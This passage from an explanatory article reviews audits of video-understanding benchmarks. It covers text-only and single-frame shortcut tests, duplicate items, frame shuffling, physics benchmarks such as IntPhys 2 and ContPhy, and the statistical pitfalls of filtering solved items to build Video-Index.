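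Among benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, 30 of 89 (34%) broke before any visual input, compared with 5 of 26 (19%) released through 2024. Song and colleagues suggest this is partly because designers increasingly use language models to write questions and answers, which can leave clues in the text. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a trend is modest. With only 26 older benchmarks, the 15-point difference has a standard error of about nine points. The median advantage of a blind reader over chance also didn't rise steadily. It was 14 points for benchmarks from 2023, 8 for 2024, 21 for 2025 and 13 for 2026.

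### Duplicate items

In 63 of the benchmarks, at least half the questions are near-duplicates of others in the same test. To measure how much variety remains, Song and colleagues compared the frames and questions of 200 items from each benchmark and calculated an effective size, which ranges from 1 if all the items are identical to 200 if they have nothing in common. A set of 100 identical pairs would have an effective size of 100. The median was 32, and 39 benchmarks had 20 or less.

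Duplicates are most harmful when they share an answer. TimeScope, a long-video benchmark, repeats questions with the same options and the same answer, even when the videos have different lengths. An attacker with access to other TimeScope items scored 82 points above chance.

A matched set, by contrast, contains near-duplicates by design. Every clip in IntPhys 2 has the same question, so all its questions count as near-duplicates and its effective size is only 5. But access to other items gave attackers a lead of only 1.1 points, because similar clips have opposite answers. On NaturalBench-Video, the best attacker with that access scored 16 points below chance.

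### The benchmarks of physical reasoning

Few of the 115 benchmarks are mainly about physics. Song and colleagues label 20 of them "spatial and physical", but many of those concern distances, directions and room layouts. The table shows three that are closer to physical reasoning. ContPhy covers materials such as liquids and cloth, and PAI-Bench-U tests understanding of the physical world for uses such as robotics. The first four columns are accuracies in percent, and the fifth is the share of full-video accuracy that remained after shuffling.

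| | Text only | One frame | Frame captions | 32 frames | Kept after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys 2 | 52 | 50 | 52 | 57 | 102% |
| ContPhy | 33 | 47 | 34 | 56 | 88% |
| PAI-Bench-U | 34 | 50 | 43 | 61 | – |

IntPhys 2 counts as broken at the frame step, but this doesn't show that captions can replace its videos. Guessing gives 50%, and the reference model scored only 57.0%, so an attacker needed only 52.0% to break the benchmark. The caption reader got 52.3%, one more correct answer out of 300 than it needed. Nine attackers had tried by that step. If nine attackers guessed independently on 300 two-option items, the best score would average about 54%, so a benchmark without any shortcuts would probably have broken too.

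The reference model barely used the video. It got 118 clips right only when it had the frames and 103 right only when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Shuffling the frames can barely lower the accuracy of a model this close to guessing, so the 102% isn't evidence that frame order is irrelevant to IntPhys 2.

The result changes if the reference is a stronger model, such as Claude Opus 5. It scored 64.3% on the sampled clips with 32 frames, which would raise the threshold to 59.3%, far above the caption reader's score. Claude Opus 5's score is also clearly above chance and above the 55.63% that Gemini 2.5 Flash got on the main set in 2025, but it is still about 30 points below people's.

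ContPhy's results are more informative. An attacker would need to score about 51% to break it, and a model given one frame scores 47%. Shuffling the frames removes about 7 of the 16 points by which the full-video score exceeds chance, so order seems to matter. On PAI-Bench-U, models score 11 points higher with the full video than with one frame. But PAI-Bench-U shares 191 of its sampled questions with PhysicalAI, another benchmark in the audit, and the two get nearly identical scores, so the audit is close to counting one benchmark twice.

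These rows show why findings about general video benchmarks may not apply to tests of physics. The wording of a question about a film or a lecture can reveal a lot about the answer, but the question in IntPhys 2 is always the same, so its wording can't hint at which answer is correct. The most likely shortcuts in IntPhys 2 are in the pixels, which the audit did not cover.

### How much does the video add?

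Other audits sort individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. *Video-Oasis* found that models could solve about 55% of the questions it examined without the video or without its temporal context.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *TEMPCORE*, tested whether it matters which frames a model receives. For each question, they used an image-text model to rank the frames by how well they matched the question and its correct answer. They then gave eight video-language models either the 32 best-matching frames or the 32 worst. A question's frame sensitivity is

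average over models of (correct with the best frames − correct with the worst)

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If six of the eight models are right with the best frames and two with the worst, the sensitivity is (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5. Ok and Lee counted a question as sensitive above 0.15, which requires a net change in more than one model.

Another test replaced the frames with grey images to find which questions the models could still answer. Across six benchmarks, only 5.5% to 31% of questions depended on both the pictures and the choice of frames. Frame choice mattered most for long videos, where the best frames raised accuracy by 10.2 points over the worst, compared with 3.5 points for short videos.

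This measure would work badly on most physics clips because they are short. Ok and Lee extract ten frames a second, so a three-second clip has 30 frames. The "best" and "worst" 32 frames are then the same, and the sensitivity is zero even if the question depends entirely on the order of events. A ten-second clip has about 100 frames, but the method spreads its choices across the seconds of the video, so even the worst frames would usually include part of the event. A low sensitivity means that a model doesn't need help finding the right moment, but it may still need to follow what happens.

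*Accuracy Without Grounding* (Lee, 2026) tested 20 models on the same questions with the original video and with a black screen. The visual dependency gap is the difference in accuracy between the two conditions. For three models tested on 600 questions from Video-MME, a general video benchmark, the gap was between 24 and 31 percentage points. Only 10.3% of the questions were ones that all three models got right with the video and wrong without it.

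The wording of a question can greatly affect whether a model can answer it without seeing the video. On MVBench, another general benchmark, 86% of questions about scene transitions could be answered with a black screen in place of the video, compared with 28% of questions about changes of state. Lee attributes this gap to the meaning of the questions, because a question about a scene transition already describes much of what happened. Correct answers were more unevenly spread for the state-change questions, so an uneven spread doesn't explain the gap.

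Lee concludes that accuracy and dependence on the video are separate, but one of the main examples is weaker than it looks. InternVL2-8B beat Qwen2-VL-7B on MVBench with the video (p = 0.0003), but the two were indistinguishable with a black screen (p = 0.53). This suggests that InternVL2's advantage came from the video, so in this case the more accurate model also depended on it more. The comparison on Video-MME supports Lee better. Accuracies there differed significantly with a black screen but not with the video, so models with similar scores can get different amounts of help from the text.

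In 16 open models, Lee also found that most of the benefit of video came from having several different frames, and almost none from having them in order. Either the questions don't depend on order or the models can't use it. The sharp drop on TVBench in the audit by Song and colleagues shows that a newer model can use order when the questions require it. A shuffling test therefore needs at least one model that has already been shown to use frame order on another benchmark.

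### Removing the solved items

The obvious response to an audit is to delete every item that an attacker solved. Song and colleagues did this to 381,614 questions and used the remainder to build Video-Index, a benchmark of 840 hard items. They removed a question if Qwen3-VL-8B answered it from the text, the options or one frame, or if the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B answered it from 32 frames, either shuffled or in order. The in-order test removes questions that the model may have answered properly by using the whole video, so it selects for difficulty as well as for the absence of shortcuts.

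Filtering also removes many good questions because attackers guess the right answer by luck. If five attackers guess independently on a four-option question with no shortcut, all five are wrong only 0.75⁵ ≈ 24% of the time, so filtering removes about 76% of such questions. The attacks by Song and colleagues also removed 76% of the distinct questions, so the share removed is not an estimate of how many questions had shortcuts. The removals were not necessarily all luck, however, because attacks by the same model tend to succeed on the same questions and the number of options varies.

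Two-option tests would lose more items, keeping only 0.5⁵ ≈ 3% of them. To reduce the role of luck, an auditor can reshuffle the options each round and remove a question only if the attacker answers correctly every time. An attacker guessing at random would answer a four-option question correctly in all of four rounds only 0.4% of the time.

Scores on a filtered test also depend on which model did the filtering. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 1.4% on Video-Index without the video, far below chance, because the team had removed the questions it answered correctly without watching. Claude Opus 5, which was not used for the filtering, scores 21.3% without the video. The 1.4% is therefore not evidence that the remaining questions are free of shortcuts. Song and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a test filtered with one family of models can be unfair to that family, and they exclude Qwen3-VL-8B when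 comparing Video-Index rankings with other rankings.

The selection may favour Claude Opus 5, which checked the answers to the hardest candidates against the frames before they could enter the final set. If it rejected some correct answers because it had misread the video, the set lost questions it would probably have got wrong. It later scored 56.8%, while the nine open models scored between 9.4% and 19.0% with the same kind of input. Much of that gap is probably real, but a test with human-checked answers would measure it more fairly.

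Deleting single clips from a physics test can also create a shortcut. For example, IntPhys 2 has a set of four matched clips of a ball and a brick. If a filter deletes the clip in which the ball goes through the brick, every remaining clip where the ball goes straight is possible, so a model can accept a straight path without checking for a brick. Designers who filter matched clips should keep or delete the whole set.

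### Shortcuts that need the whole video

A benchmark that passes an audit may still have shortcuts that the auditors didn't test for. All five steps remove information, so they can't reveal a shortcut that requires the complete video. For example, a model can answer CLEVRER's easy counterfactual questions by reporting what happened in the clip. A test without the video would miss this shortcut, and tests with one frame or shuffled frames might miss it too.

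Rendering noise is a similar problem. The program that found the impossible clip in nearly every IntPhys pair compared the two complete clips frame by frame, in their original order, which none of the attackers in the audit does. Minimal pairs such as those in MVP don't remove this kind of clue, and the shuffling test in InfiniteWorld would not detect it.

To look for these shortcuts, an auditor must build an attacker that gets the whole video but lacks the ability being tested. For matched clips, that could be a classifier trained on simple pixel statistics, like the one Hristov and colleagues used on IntPhys 2. For counterfactual questions, it could be a model that gets the question without its "what if" condition. These attackers take more work to build than a blind reader because the auditor first has to guess what the shortcut might be.
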